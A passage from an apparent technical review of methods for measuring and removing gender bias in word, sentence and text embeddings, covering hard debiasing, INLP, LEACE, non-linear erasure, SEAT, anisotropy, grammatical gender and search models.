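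Words can still cluster by their original gender lean after removal. Suppose, as an invented example, that vectors have three entries, for gender, caring and machinery. "Nurse" and "midwife" are both (0.28, 0.96, 0), and "mechanic" and "welder" are both (−0.28, 0, 0.96). Removing the gender entry and rescaling puts the first two words at (0, 1, 0) and the other two at (0, 0, 1). None of the four words is now closer to "she" than to "he", but the two groups are as easy to tell apart as before, so anyone who knows that "nurse" used to lean female can guess that "midwife" did too.

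The example also raises a doubt about the tests, because the two groups differ in subject as well as gender. The most male words in the Google News embedding included "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman", and "teammates" and "knee surgery" were also in the top 500. Many of these are sports terms, so k-means may partly be separating sports reporting from other news. Repeating the test with a direction unrelated to gender would help. If k-means separated the words at the two ends of that direction equally well after its removal, the 92.5% result would be weaker evidence about gender in particular.

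In *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, George, Chew and Needell (2023) make the related criticism that nobody knows how dispersed stereotyped words should be, since a word's stereotype often follows from its ordinary meaning. "Nurse" and "midwife", for example, would be close even without stereotypes. George et al. prefer to test particular links that meaning does not explain, such as the one between "engineer" and "handsome". A sentence like "he is a handsome engineer" fits two stereotypes about men, so a stereotyped corpus contains more sentences like it than ones about sentimental engineers, even if nobody thinks engineers are especially handsome.

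Their remedy is to correct the co-occurrence counts before training. Suppose "engineer" refers to a man twice as often as to a woman, and writers call male engineers handsome three times as often as female ones. If "engineer" referred to men and women equally often, it would occur with "handsome" only

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times 3 + \tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac23 \times 3 + \tfrac13 \times 1} = \frac{6}{7}$$

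as often, so the program reduces the count by a seventh. In their GloVe embeddings this weakened some indirect stereotypes, but not all, at a small cost in general quality.

Gonen and Goldberg's tests are also limited because their labels, including those that decide which neighbours count as male, come from the original gender direction. They acknowledge that this is an approximation, since the altered vectors no longer show a word's social bias directly. Any fault in the direction also affects the labels. For example, if frequent words lean male partly because "he" is more common than "she", a classifier could recover some of the labels from traces of word frequency.

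### Unlisted pairs or a deeper pattern?

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the surviving groups are consistent with their debiasing theorem, because the theorem covers only the gender pairs on the researcher's list and a handful of pairs cannot cover every trace of gender. Gonen and Goldberg see a more basic problem. They think the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but "does not determine it".

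If the surviving gender information came only from missing pairs, a longer list should eventually remove it. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed the difference vectors of all ten of Bolukbasi and colleagues' pairs from a GloVe embedding, and a linear classifier could still identify the original gender of 80.7% of words. When they instead removed ten directions that an algorithm had learned from thousands of gendered words, accuracy fell to 54.4%. The learned directions had an advantage because the algorithm chose them to defeat this kind of classifier, but the result still suggests that adding pairs is an inefficient way to remove gender.

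The theorem and the clustering results are compatible because the theorem concerns a word's links with the listed gender words, while the clusters come from its links with other stereotyped words. Gonen and Goldberg's description is more useful for someone worried about what a program can infer from a word.

### Removing one direction after another

The algorithm that learned those ten directions is iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Ravfogel and colleagues first labelled 7,500 male-leaning, 7,500 female-leaning and 7,500 neutral words by their projection onto the he–she direction. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the groups apart. Such a classifier works by taking the inner product of each word vector *x* with a vector of weights *w*, so subtracting the component along *w* makes it useless:

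$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \frac{x \cdot w}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

A new classifier can often still predict the groups from what is left, so the program trains one, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than guessing. With three groups, each classifier has more than one weight vector, and the program removes the directions of them all.

After 35 rounds of removal, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. K-means no longer recovered the two groups, and none of the three association tests with names was significant.

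The neighbour score changed much less. For occupations, its correlation with the original score fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of "chemist", which may still count as male because its neighbours are other science words that used to lean male. To lower that score, a program would have to move "chemist" away from "physicist".

INLP also left enough information for a small neural network to recover the original gender with 85.0% accuracy. The kind of non-linear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than guessing on the same vectors, so a researcher who ran only their test would have concluded that the gender information was gone.

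### Making the averages equal

Ravfogel and colleagues took the number of rounds as a sign that gender occupies dozens or even hundreds of directions. Later work suggests that much of this number is due to how INLP picks directions. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) point out in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that INLP's classifier looks for the direction with the widest gap between two groups. Removing that direction ensures that no linear boundary separates the groups perfectly, but another boundary may still separate them fairly well, depending on how the points are spread afterwards.

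Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear classifier trained by minimising a convex loss, as nearly all are, can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector. Equal averages are enough to prevent a better guess because, with a convex loss, the classifier's average loss is at least as large as it would be if each word moved to the average of its group. If those averages are equal, all the words would then be at a single point, where no classifier can separate them.

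For two groups, making the averages equal requires removing only one direction. Let δ (delta) be the average female-leaning vector minus the average male-leaning one, μ the average of all the vectors, and Σ (sigma) their covariance matrix, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) then becomes

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\; \delta$$

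LEACE rescales the space so that the vectors spread equally in all directions, removes the direction that separates the groups, and then undoes the rescaling. Suppose that vectors have two uncorrelated entries with variances of 4 and 1, and that δ, the difference between the group averages, is (2, 1). For a vector that lies (2, 0) from the overall average, LEACE subtracts half of δ, or (1, 0.5), while an ordinary projection subtracts (1.6, 0.8). Both methods make the group averages equal, but LEACE's average squared change is smaller, at 2.5 compared with 3.4. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other linear method that makes the group averages equal has a smaller average squared change.

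Hard debiasing and LEACE each remove a single direction. Hard debiasing estimates it from pairs such as "she" and "he", while LEACE estimates it from the words whose gender information is to be removed. This is why LEACE can stop a linear classifier from predicting the gender associations of those words in cases where hard debiasing leaves much of that information in place.

Removing fewer dimensions also preserves more of the other information in the vectors. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT's vectors, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still left some of the part-of-speech information.

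The guarantee holds for the data used to compute the averages. In new data the averages will differ slightly, so a classifier may do somewhat better than chance. Both methods also need gender labels, which for word embeddings have usually come from the he–she direction.

### Non-linear classifiers

Two groups of words can have the same average vector and still differ in other ways. Suppose that after erasure half of the female-leaning words are at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), while half of the male-leaning words are at (1, −1) and half at (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so a linear classifier trained in the usual way learns nothing. But multiplying a word's two coordinates gives 1 for every female-leaning word and −1 for every male-leaning one. A small neural network can learn a rule like this, which is how such a network could recover gender after INLP.

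One response is to train the embedding against an adversary, a second network that tries to predict gender. Gonen and Goldberg expected this to leave the same traces as hard debiasing, but did not test it. Kenna (2021) tested it in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* and found that k-means recovered gender with 66% accuracy after adversarial debiasing, compared with 89% after hard debiasing. Kenna's vectors came from a single book and covered only 1,312 words, so the result may not apply to a normal embedding.

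Other methods are designed to make the groups' whole distributions match. LEOPARD, described by Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, looks for a projection that gives male-leaning, female-leaning and neutral words the same distribution. It can equalise the groups' averages first. In a test on GloVe vectors for about 22,000 words, a non-linear classifier distinguished male-leaning from female-leaning words with 100% accuracy before LEOPARD was applied and 51.8% afterwards, which is close to chance.

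Saillenfest and Lemberger also measured how much erasure damaged the embedding. For each word, they compared the nearest half of the vocabulary before and after erasure. The two halves overlapped by 76%. Unrelated vectors would overlap by 50%, so roughly half of the overlap beyond chance was lost. The correlation with people's similarity ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.64. That is a modest drop for a general-purpose embedding, but much larger than the drop from hard debiasing, which left such correlations almost unchanged.

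Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested several earlier erasers on short biographies. Even after the best eraser was applied, non-linear classifiers still identified a person's gender 8 to 14 percentage points more often than chance. Their own method, Obliviator, reduced the classifiers' accuracy to chance by removing the statistical dependence between the vectors and gender in small steps. It lost less information about people's occupations with vectors from newer language models, such as DeepSeek, than with BERT. They infer that how much information is lost depends partly on how a model stores gender, and not only on how gender and occupation are related in the world.

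#### Can non-linear erasure come with a guarantee?

Belrose and colleagues conjectured that nobody can feasibly hide an attribute such as gender from every non-linear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless they know in detail how the data arose.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) gives conditions under which erasure would be complete. Its method turns each vector into a code, then rebuilds the vector from the code and a gender label. If the code is statistically independent of gender and the rebuilding is perfect, the code contains everything in the vector except gender. In practice training only approaches these conditions, but the method kept more occupational information than Obliviator at the same level of gender leakage.

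The proof also assumes that gender is independent of all other information in the vector. This is false for most text about people, since the other information includes occupation, and nurses are mostly women. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that without independence, it is impossible to erase gender completely and preserve everything else. In a simulation, small departures from independence caused only small losses.

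### Screening CVs

Leftover gender information does no harm in a program that doesn't use it. Gonen and Goldberg worry most about classifiers that learn from past decisions. Suppose an employer has favoured men, and many successful CVs contain the word "captain". A program trained on those CVs will also favour words with vectors similar to that of "captain", even words that were not in the CVs. Their own classifier generalised in this way when it learned from 1,000 words and labelled 4,000 others. They consider such generalisation a more likely route to discrimination than a direct association with "he" or "she".

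First names can also carry gender associations, as in Bolukbasi and colleagues' example of John's and Mary's web pages. Using association tests, Gonen and Goldberg found that male names were still closer than female names to career and mathematics words after hard debiasing.

The test closest to one on CVs uses almost 400,000 online biographies. A program reads each biography and predicts the person's profession from a list of 28. For each profession, we can take the difference between the share of women and the share of men whom the program classifies correctly. The gender gap in the table is the root mean square of these differences over all professions.

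| Vectors and erasure method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText word vectors, INLP | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT, INLP | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| BERT, LEACE | 79.3% | 77.3% | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| BERT, LEACE, classifier refitted | 79.3% | 78.1% | 0.198 | 0.158 |
| BERT, LEOPARD keeping 250 dimensions | 79.5% | 70.1% | 0.156 | 0.106 |
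| BERT, LEOPARD keeping 50 dimensions | 79.5% | 54.1% | 0.156 | 0.082 |

The LEOPARD rows use a non-linear profession classifier and the other rows use a linear one, so the gaps are only roughly comparable. Still, with the strongest erasure, the program misclassified nearly half of the biographies, and the gap was not clearly smaller than with the linear methods.

With LEACE, the gap fell by more than half at first, but most of it came back when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the erased vectors. This is the most worrying case for an employer, because training a screening program on purchased "debiased" vectors would be much like refitting the classifier.

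Deleting names and pronouns from the text is less effective than INLP. With word vectors, the correlation between the gap in a profession and its share of women was 0.90 before any treatment. Ravfogel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.43 after INLP, compared with 0.71 in earlier work that deleted names and pronouns.

#### Gender within an occupation

Erasing gender across all jobs does not guarantee that it is hidden among applicants for the same job, whom employers usually compare. Ravfogel and colleagues noted in 2020 that a program might be unable to detect gender in a whole set of biographies but still detect it among the nurses. They therefore trained each of INLP's classifiers on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

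He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that for a two-way task the conflict is unavoidable. Suppose 80% of the women in a set of CVs are nurses and the rest engineers, while for men it is the other way round. A fair score for "nurse" might average 1 for nurses and 0 for engineers of either sex. Its average would then be 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, but linear erasure across the whole set requires these averages to be equal. One way to achieve that is to lower every woman's score by 0.6:

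| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.4 | 1 |
| Engineers | −0.6 | 0 |

Both sexes now average 0.2, but an employer who ranks nurses by this score would put the average man well above the average woman. Other adjustments, such as separating nurses from engineers more sharply for one sex, also leave a gender difference within at least one occupation. Non-linear erasure has the same problem, because a representation that is completely independent of gender and still distinguishes nurses from engineers must contain some information about gender within an occupation.

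*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) modifies linear erasure to keep the vectors' covariance with the task label, here the profession. This tends to preserve accuracy on the biographies better when profession and gender are strongly related. He and colleagues show that the method must still leave gender differences within at least one group.

Their alternative, TC-LEACE, makes the averages for women and men equal within each occupation but leaves the overall difference that occupation explains. They tested it on images. In chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube. After ordinary LEACE, a program could still detect tubes from the erased vectors among patients with the same diagnosis, even though overall it did worse than a program given only the diagnosis, which would normally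 suggest that the erasure had worked. TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost on the diagnosis, but it was not clearly better than LEACE at hiding the tubes.

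## The same problems in sentence, image and language model embeddings

A gender score needs examples of each gender, a vector for the difference between them, and a way to compare other items with that vector. The examples can be words, sentences, photographs of faces or the internal states of a language model, since all of these can be represented as vectors. In each case, the cosine-difference score depends on the average female example minus the average male one. That difference includes everything that separates the two sets on average, whether or not it relates to gender. With word lists, this included the legal sense of "grandfather" and the high frequency of "he". Sentences and photographs contain far more than single words do, so their average differences can include more that is irrelevant. Newer models also require choices that static embeddings do not, and in some of them the vectors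 are arranged in ways that make cosines misleading.

### Sentences in place of words

A contextual model such as BERT has no single vector for "nurse", so a researcher has to put the word into some text, run the model and choose one of the output vectors. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) does this with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which inserts each word from a WEAT list into short templates, such as "This is ..." and "... is here", and applies the WEAT formulas to the sentence vectors. The paper calls these templates "semantically bleached" because the other words are supposed to add no relevant meaning.

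SEAT can also test stereotypes that single words cannot express. One is the double bind, in which people find a woman less likeable if she clearly succeeds in a typically male job, and less competent if her success is uncertain. May and colleagues tested for it with both bleached templates and meaningful ones about engineers. Puttick, Ikae and colleagues (2025) point out in *A systematic review of bias detection methods for non-English word embeddings* that BERT and GPT had larger effect sizes with the meaningful templates. May and colleagues reported mixed results with "suspicious patterns of sensitivity", and suggested that the test's assumptions may not hold in general.

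Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, checked whether the templates are interchangeable. They drew 20 random subsets of ten for each gender from lists of stereotypically male and female professions, and calculated SEAT scores with each of 11 templates. If the templates added nothing, they would rank the subsets in much the same order, but many of the correlations between bleached templates were very weak, and some were negative. The scores from "There is the ..." and "The ... is there", which contain the same words, had a slight negative correlation.

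They also measured how much meaning each template adds. They had the model predict a hidden word in each template and compared the probabilities with those for "This is the ...". A distance of zero would mean identical predictions. These are some of the distances for gendered words:

| Template | Intended as bleached? | Distance from "This is the ..." |
|---|---|---|
| It is the ... | yes | 0.05 |
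| There is the ... | yes | 0.06 |
| The ... is there. | yes | 0.14 |
| The ... is here. | yes | 0.22 |
| The ... is a (blank). | yes | 0.83 |
| The ... is a nurse with superior technical skills. | no | 0.72 |
| The ... is an engineer. | no | 1.49 |

By this measure, one of the bleached templates is further from "This is the ..." than a sentence about a nurse is. A small distance does not guarantee agreement either, since "There is the ..." and "The ... is there" are both close to the reference template.

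The ranking test is demanding because random subsets of a single list probably differ little in how stereotyped they are, so a small effect of the template can reorder them. Comparing obviously different lists, such as occupations and kitchen utensils, would probably produce better agreement. But researchers often use SEAT for fine comparisons, such as between a model before and after debiasing, and the experiment gives reason for caution about those.

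The choice of vector also affects the result. May and colleagues represented each sentence by BERT's output at a marker that opens every input. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, instead used the vector of the target word inside the sentence, in 92 tests, 34 of them about gender. Delobelle and colleagues found that results from different templates agreed with each other better when computed from the target word's vector than from the marker's. They still advise researchers to avoid measures based on embeddings and to test applications.

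*Guilt by Association* (2026) suggests why a neutral context is hard to find. It gave nine language models a sentence containing a concept associated with one gender, then asked for the likely gender of the person described. Concepts associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8% even when they were only part of the scene and had nothing to do with the person. The shift in the models' probabilities for the next pronoun was 81% as large as when the concept did concern the person. Words unrelated to a person can therefore affect the gender a model infers. However, the paper measured the models' outputs, not embedding scores, and it chose concepts for their gender associations, unlike the words in "This is the ...".

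One alternative to templates is to average a word's vector over a sample of real sentences. This replaces one arbitrary sentence with twenty or more, but the result then depends on the corpus they come from.

SEAT is still used. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025), which presents a model for matching people with jobs and skills, ran two gender tests on that model and on an older one, MPNet. All the associations were statistically significant. The paper warns that a non-significant result would have meant only that the test failed to detect bias, not that there was none. The two models' effect sizes are hard to compare because MPNet's similarities are cosines between whole-sentence embeddings, while the new model's come from matching individual words.

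### Gender pairs in pretrained models

Gender pairs disagree in contextual models as they do in static ones. Schröder and colleagues showed this in BERT, where two unusual pairs dominated the first principal component. They also scored job titles, and found that stereotypically male and female jobs were separate or almost separate in DistilBERT but had similar scores in the original GPT, where the effect size was low. They infer that a large difference in effect size can still indicate a real difference between models, although smaller differences can mislead.

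Their distance of 0.842 between the average male and female words in GPT-2 was probably also computed from vectors that had not been scaled to length one, as the impossible figure for XLNet was. In measurements described below, two vectors from GPT-2's final layer typically have a cosine of about 0.997, so they would be only about 0.08 apart if scaled to length one.

Low effect sizes are also doubtful when unrelated vectors have a cosine of 0.997, because an association may be present but too small to show up in the cosines.

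### When all the vectors point the same way

Suppose "she" is (1, 0), "he" is (−1, 0) and "nurse" is (0.2, 0.98). "Nurse" has a cosine of 0.2 with "she" and −0.2 with "he", so it leans female by 0.4. Now give every vector a third entry of 10. The cosines become 0.992 and 0.988, and the lean shrinks from 0.4 to 0.004. This happens because the third entry is so large that all the vectors point in nearly the same direction, even though the three words keep the same positions relative to one another.

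WEAT's effect size divides by the spread of the scores, so shrinking every score equally would not change it. But the scores are distorted when words differ in the dominant entry. If "she" has a third entry of 5 while "he" and "nurse" keep 10, the cosine of "nurse" is 0.980 with "she" and 0.988 with "he". "Nurse" now leans male because of a dimension unrelated to nursing or gender.

Researchers call an embedding *anisotropic* when its vectors crowd into a few directions like this. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, tested a correction called whitening. If μ is the average vector and Σ the covariance matrix, whitening replaces each vector *x* with

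$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

Subtracting μ removes whatever all the vectors share, and the matrix stretches or shrinks the space until the vectors vary equally in every direction. Ono and colleagues ran ten WEAT tests on seven models before and after whitening, using averages over up to 20 sentences per word for the contextual models. The middle columns of this table give the correlation between cosines and people's ratings of word similarity, and the last column counts the tests that gained or lost statistical significance:

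| Model | Average cosine of random vectors | Match with people, before | Match with people, after | Tests changed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (Google News) | 0.059 | 0.686 | 0.661 | 3 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.477 | 0.586 | 1 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 0.718 | 0.734 | 4 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 0.536 | 0.532 | 3 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.560 | 0.658 | 5 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.446 | 0.559 | 1 |
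| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.263 | 0.620 | 5 |

The two SimCSE models are versions of BERT and RoBERTa with extra training that spreads their vectors out.

The case for whitening is strong for GPT-2. Before whitening, its cosine similarities hardly matched human judgement, and afterwards they matched it about as well as those of other models. One of the ten tests also compares musical instruments with weapons, and few people would dispute that instruments are more pleasant. In the raw GPT-2 vectors the effect size on this test was −0.87, which means weapons were closer to the pleasant words. After whitening it was 1.05.

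The gender results changed less, with five of the 21 tests gaining or losing significance. Three associations became significant, all in BERT or its SimCSE version. In BERT, for example, the effect size for science and arts rose from 0.48 to 1.15. In the Google News embedding, the associations of men with mathematics and science lost significance, but the link between male names and careers remained strong, with an effect size of 1.81 compared with 1.89 before.

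Ono and colleagues also point to GPT-2, where whitening changed the effect size from −0.58 to 0.69 for mathematics and arts, and from −0.54 to 0.81 for science and arts. They suggest that anisotropy can reverse the apparent direction of a gender association. But by their own counts, neither result was significant before or after whitening, so these reversals could be noise. The test with instruments and weapons is better evidence that the direction can reverse.

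Whitening can change a result without correcting it. It gives directions in which the vectors barely vary the same weight as directions in which they vary a lot, and some of the low-variance directions may contain mostly noise. In the Google News embedding, whitening lowered the match with human judgement on two of three benchmarks, so the raw result may be better there. For the contextual models, Ono and colleagues also estimated μ and Σ from sentences and then applied them to word vectors, which may be distributed differently. They recommend reporting both raw and whitened scores, which would at least show which results depend on the geometry.

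The average cosine is not a reliable warning sign either. RoBERTa had an average cosine of 0.954 and only one of its tests changed, while word2vec had an average of 0.059 and three changed. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple check of whether cosines are reliable for a particular model, but the check is meant for comparing texts in general, not for measuring bias.

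#### Frequent words again

Word frequency distorts contextual embeddings too. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that cosine similarity between BERT embeddings underestimates the similarity of words that are frequent in BERT's training data, compared with human judgement. This was true even for two occurrences of the same word, and after they had accounted for words with several meanings.

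In the shuffled Wikipedia, frequent words moved closer to the frequent word "he", whereas Zhou and colleagues found that BERT's cosines are too low for frequent words. A researcher therefore cannot simply transfer a correction from one kind of embedding to the other. Zhou and colleagues did not measure gender scores. Since "he" is more common than "she", it is reasonable to guess that BERT's frequency effect biases those scores, but this remains to be tested.

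### Cosines that training leaves open

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck et al., 2024) shows that in some models, training determines the inner products of the embeddings but leaves their cosines arbitrary.

The reason is easiest to see in a model that learns a table of word vectors and a table of neighbour vectors, and whose training objective depends only on inner products between the two tables. If we triple the first entry of every word vector and divide the first entry of every neighbour vector by three, each inner product between a word and a neighbour stays the same. The value of the objective therefore stays the same too, but the cosines between words change.

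Let "she" be (2, 1), "he" be (1, 2) and "nurse" be (1, 1). "Nurse" has a cosine of 0.95 with both. Tripling the first entries gives (6, 1), (3, 2) and (3, 1), and "nurse" now has a cosine of 0.99 with "she" and 0.96 with "he". Tripling the second entries instead reverses the two figures. Rescaling can therefore make "nurse" neutral, closer to "she" or closer to "he" without changing the model of the text.

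This freedom does not make every published gender score arbitrary. An objective that also penalises long vectors in both tables removes much of it, and a training program that starts from small random numbers tends to reach similar scales each time. Du and colleagues' repeated runs of skip-gram and GloVe gave mostly consistent scores, which would be unlikely if the scales varied freely. But this consistency only shows that the program usually reaches the same scales, not that the text supports those scales over others.

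Many newer embedding models, including CLIP, are trained directly on cosines. The tripling trick would change their training objective, so they do not have this particular fault.

### Languages with grammatical gender

Spanish nouns of the same grammatical gender have similar vectors because they appear near the same words, such as the article "la" for feminine nouns. "Mujer" (woman) is grammatically feminine and "hombre" (man) is masculine, so the difference between their vectors reflects grammatical gender as well as what people associate with women and men.

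As an invented example, let the first entry of a vector stand for social associations with women and the second for feminine grammar. If "mujer" (woman) is (1, 1) and "hombre" (man) is (−1, −1), the gender direction is (0.71, 0.71). "Ingeniería" (engineering) is a feminine noun for a stereotypically male field, so let it be (−0.5, 0.8). Its projection score is 0.21, on the female side, because the effect of grammar outweighs the male stereotype. A reader cannot separate the two effects from the score alone.

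Puttick and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of bias in languages other than English, several of which measured the effect of grammatical gender. Gonen et al. (2019) took 529 pairs of nouns with related meanings in both German and Italian. Pairs with the same grammatical gender were more similar, on average, than pairs with different genders. The gap was much larger than for the English translations, which rules out the possibility that same-gender pairs were just closer in meaning. McCurdy and Serbetci (2020) found that grammatical associations could be larger than the social ones WEAT is meant to detect.

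Researchers have tried several remedies. Lewis and Lupyan (2020), who compared 25 languages, matched words by grammatical gender, so that they compared "hombre" with "niños" and "mujer" with "niñas". Others include both forms of every occupation. Zhou et al. (2019) score a pair such as "doctor" and "doctora" by

$$\bigl|\, |s(w_m)| - |s(w_f)| \,\bigr|$$

where *w*ₘ is the masculine form and *w*_f the feminine one. If "doctor" leans male by 0.30 and "doctora" leans female by 0.20, the bias is 0.10. The idea is that each form should lean towards its own gender, and by the same amount. But the formula discards the sign, so an occupation with the two figures exchanged gets the same score.

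Papakyriakopoulos et al. (2020) make a similar comparison for German. They take the difference between the cosine similarity of "Mann" (man) and "Arzt" (male doctor) and that of "Frau" (woman) and "Ärztin" (female doctor). Both methods assume that the masculine and feminine forms differ only in gender. But the feminine form is probably much rarer in many texts, and the masculine form can refer to doctors in general, so word frequency and breadth of meaning may also affect the result.

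Translating the gender words causes further problems. The German "sie" can mean "she" or "they", so some researchers drop pronouns from their lists. Matthews et al. (2021) used a revised set of gender pairs in several languages and found that the word for "husband" leaned female in all of them, perhaps because writers often mention husbands when writing about wives. In some of the languages, the first principal component also fell well short of explaining a large majority of the variance, so the single gender direction that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in English may not exist in the same form in other languages.

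### Text-embedding models for search

A text-embedding model turns a whole document into one vector. Search engines and job sites use these models to find the documents closest to a query, so the search engine that Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined is a realistic concern. Some researchers apply the older tests to these models unchanged, as Kitahara and Yamaguchi did with job advertisements. Others have designed new measures, which can have the same flaws as the older tests.

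#### A score that depends on the spread of the vectors

Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, tested six models of the kind that recruitment systems use on 99,000 real biographies from 28 professions. For each profession, Yadav calculated the average cosine between men's biographies and women's, and treated a low average as a sign of gender bias. E5-Base, a widely used model, averaged 0.776 over all professions. A version fine-tuned by knowledge distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce the outputs of another, averaged 0.599 and was lower than E5-Base in all 28 professions.

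An earlier version of Yadav's analysis treated every pairing of a man with a woman as a separate observation, up to 290 million for one profession, and found a p-value of practically zero for a difference of 0.0046. The pairings are not independent, because each biography occurs in thousands of them. Yadav corrected this by comparing the models' averages across the 28 professions. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak had warned that averaging cosines before a test can give false confidence. Yadav's first attempt shows that skipping the averaging does not solve this unless the test also accounts for which cosines share a text.

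The corrected p-value, about 0.000000007, is as small as the test allows with 28 professions. It confirms that the cosines fell, but not that gender had anything to do with it. If $\bar m$ and $\bar f$ are the average vectors of the men's and women's biographies in a profession, the average cosine is

$$\bar m \cdot \bar f = \tfrac12\left( \|\bar m\|^2 + \|\bar f\|^2 - \|\bar m - \bar f\|^2 \right)$$

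Only the last term concerns a difference between men and women. The first two depend on how similar the biographies are within each sex. If men and women had the same average vector, the score would be 0.776 for an embedding where that vector's length is 0.88 and 0.599 for one where it is 0.77. Neither embedding would distinguish the sexes on average, but by Yadav's measure the second would be much more biased.

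Yadav checked for this kind of problem by subtracting the overall average vector and, separately, by removing the dominant components. The difference between the two models was unstable under these changes and sometimes reversed, which is direct evidence that dominant dimensions can distort a measure of gender bias in modern text-embedding models.

The training method may explain the drop. Yadav mentions MarginMSE as an example of a distillation objective. It trains a model to reproduce the gap between another model's scores for a relevant and an irrelevant document. Adding the same amount to every score leaves these gaps unchanged, so the overall level of the cosines can shift. If the distilled models were trained this way, the fall of 0.18 could be a side effect unrelated to gender. Comparing men's biographies with other men's, and women's with other women's, would help show whether it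 is.

Yadav still concludes that distillation increases bias, because a second test, StereoSet, gave a similar result. StereoSet checks whether a model places a sentence closer to a stereotyped continuation than to an anti-stereotyped one. In the profession category, the difference was 0.0018 for E5-Base and 0.0129 for the distilled version (p = 0.0004). A wider spread of cosines would not easily explain so large a rise. But that category covers what people think of professions, not which gender they associate with them. In the gender category, the distilled version scored 0.0132, which was significant, while a version fine-tuned in another way scored 0.0142, which was not. Yadav did not test whether any two models differed significantly on StereoSet. The evidence that distillation strengthens gender stereotypes is therefore weak.

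#### Gender and relevance in the same components

Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) studied the internal workings of five search models in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*. They used 118 queries, such as "how to become CEO", with documents in male, female and neutral versions that differ only in gendered words. To find where in a model a difference in ranking score arises, they ran the model on two versions, copied one component's activations from the first run into the second, and measured how much the score changed.

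The gender signal was already present in the input embeddings, the static table at the start of each model. In most of the models, a few attention heads (components that move information between words) in the last two layers then passed it on to the document's vector. Switching these heads off reduced the differences between the gendered and neutral versions of documents, but not for some of the pairs that differed most.

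In those pairs, the neutral word also appeared in the query. For the query "when is a partner too tall?", a document about a "partner" shares that word with the query, while one about a "boyfriend" does not. The same heads respond to gender and to matching words, so a vector computed by subtracting gendered documents from neutral ones may contain some word matching as well as gender.

Chen and colleagues then computed such difference vectors and added multiples of them to the model's activations, a method called steering. At the attention heads, steering worked as expected, favouring the female documents in one direction and the male ones in the other. At the input embeddings, steering in either direction made the two scores more alike, which a vector that represented only gender should not do. Chen and colleagues suggest that the vector may have acted as noise. They could check this by adding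 random vectors of the same length.

They showed that gender and word matching share components, and they suspect but have not shown that their steering vectors mix the two. If the vectors do, using them to reduce a model's sensitivity to gender could also worsen its search results. The earlier benchmarks for hard debiasing did not test search, so they were unlikely to detect such a decline.

#### Information is not a stereotype

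*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large to embed the CVs, essays, reference letters and transcripts of university applicants. A linear model could predict the applicants' gender from the vectors so well that, given a random man and a random woman, it would tell which was which 99.6% of the time.

Classifiers have also recovered gender from hard-debiased word vectors, but those classifiers recovered the gender association that words like "nurse" had before debiasing. Here the model recovered the applicant's gender, which a reference letter usually states by calling the applicant "he" or "she". An embedding that preserves a document's content will preserve this too. The result shows that leaving gender out of the other data does not keep it out of an admissions model trained on past decisions, but it is not evidence that the embedding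 links women to particular subjects or abilities.

Names may also distort the results of gender tests. *What is in a name?* (2025) found that text-embedding models could rate two short stories as more similar when they shared names than when they shared a plot. WEAT and SEAT often use first names to represent men and women. If names dominate a sentence's vector, a test with "Amy" and "John" may partly measure other associations of those names, such as age and ethnicity. The paper did not run gender tests, so the size of this effect on them is unknown, but repeating the tests with several sets of names would reveal it.

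### Image-text models

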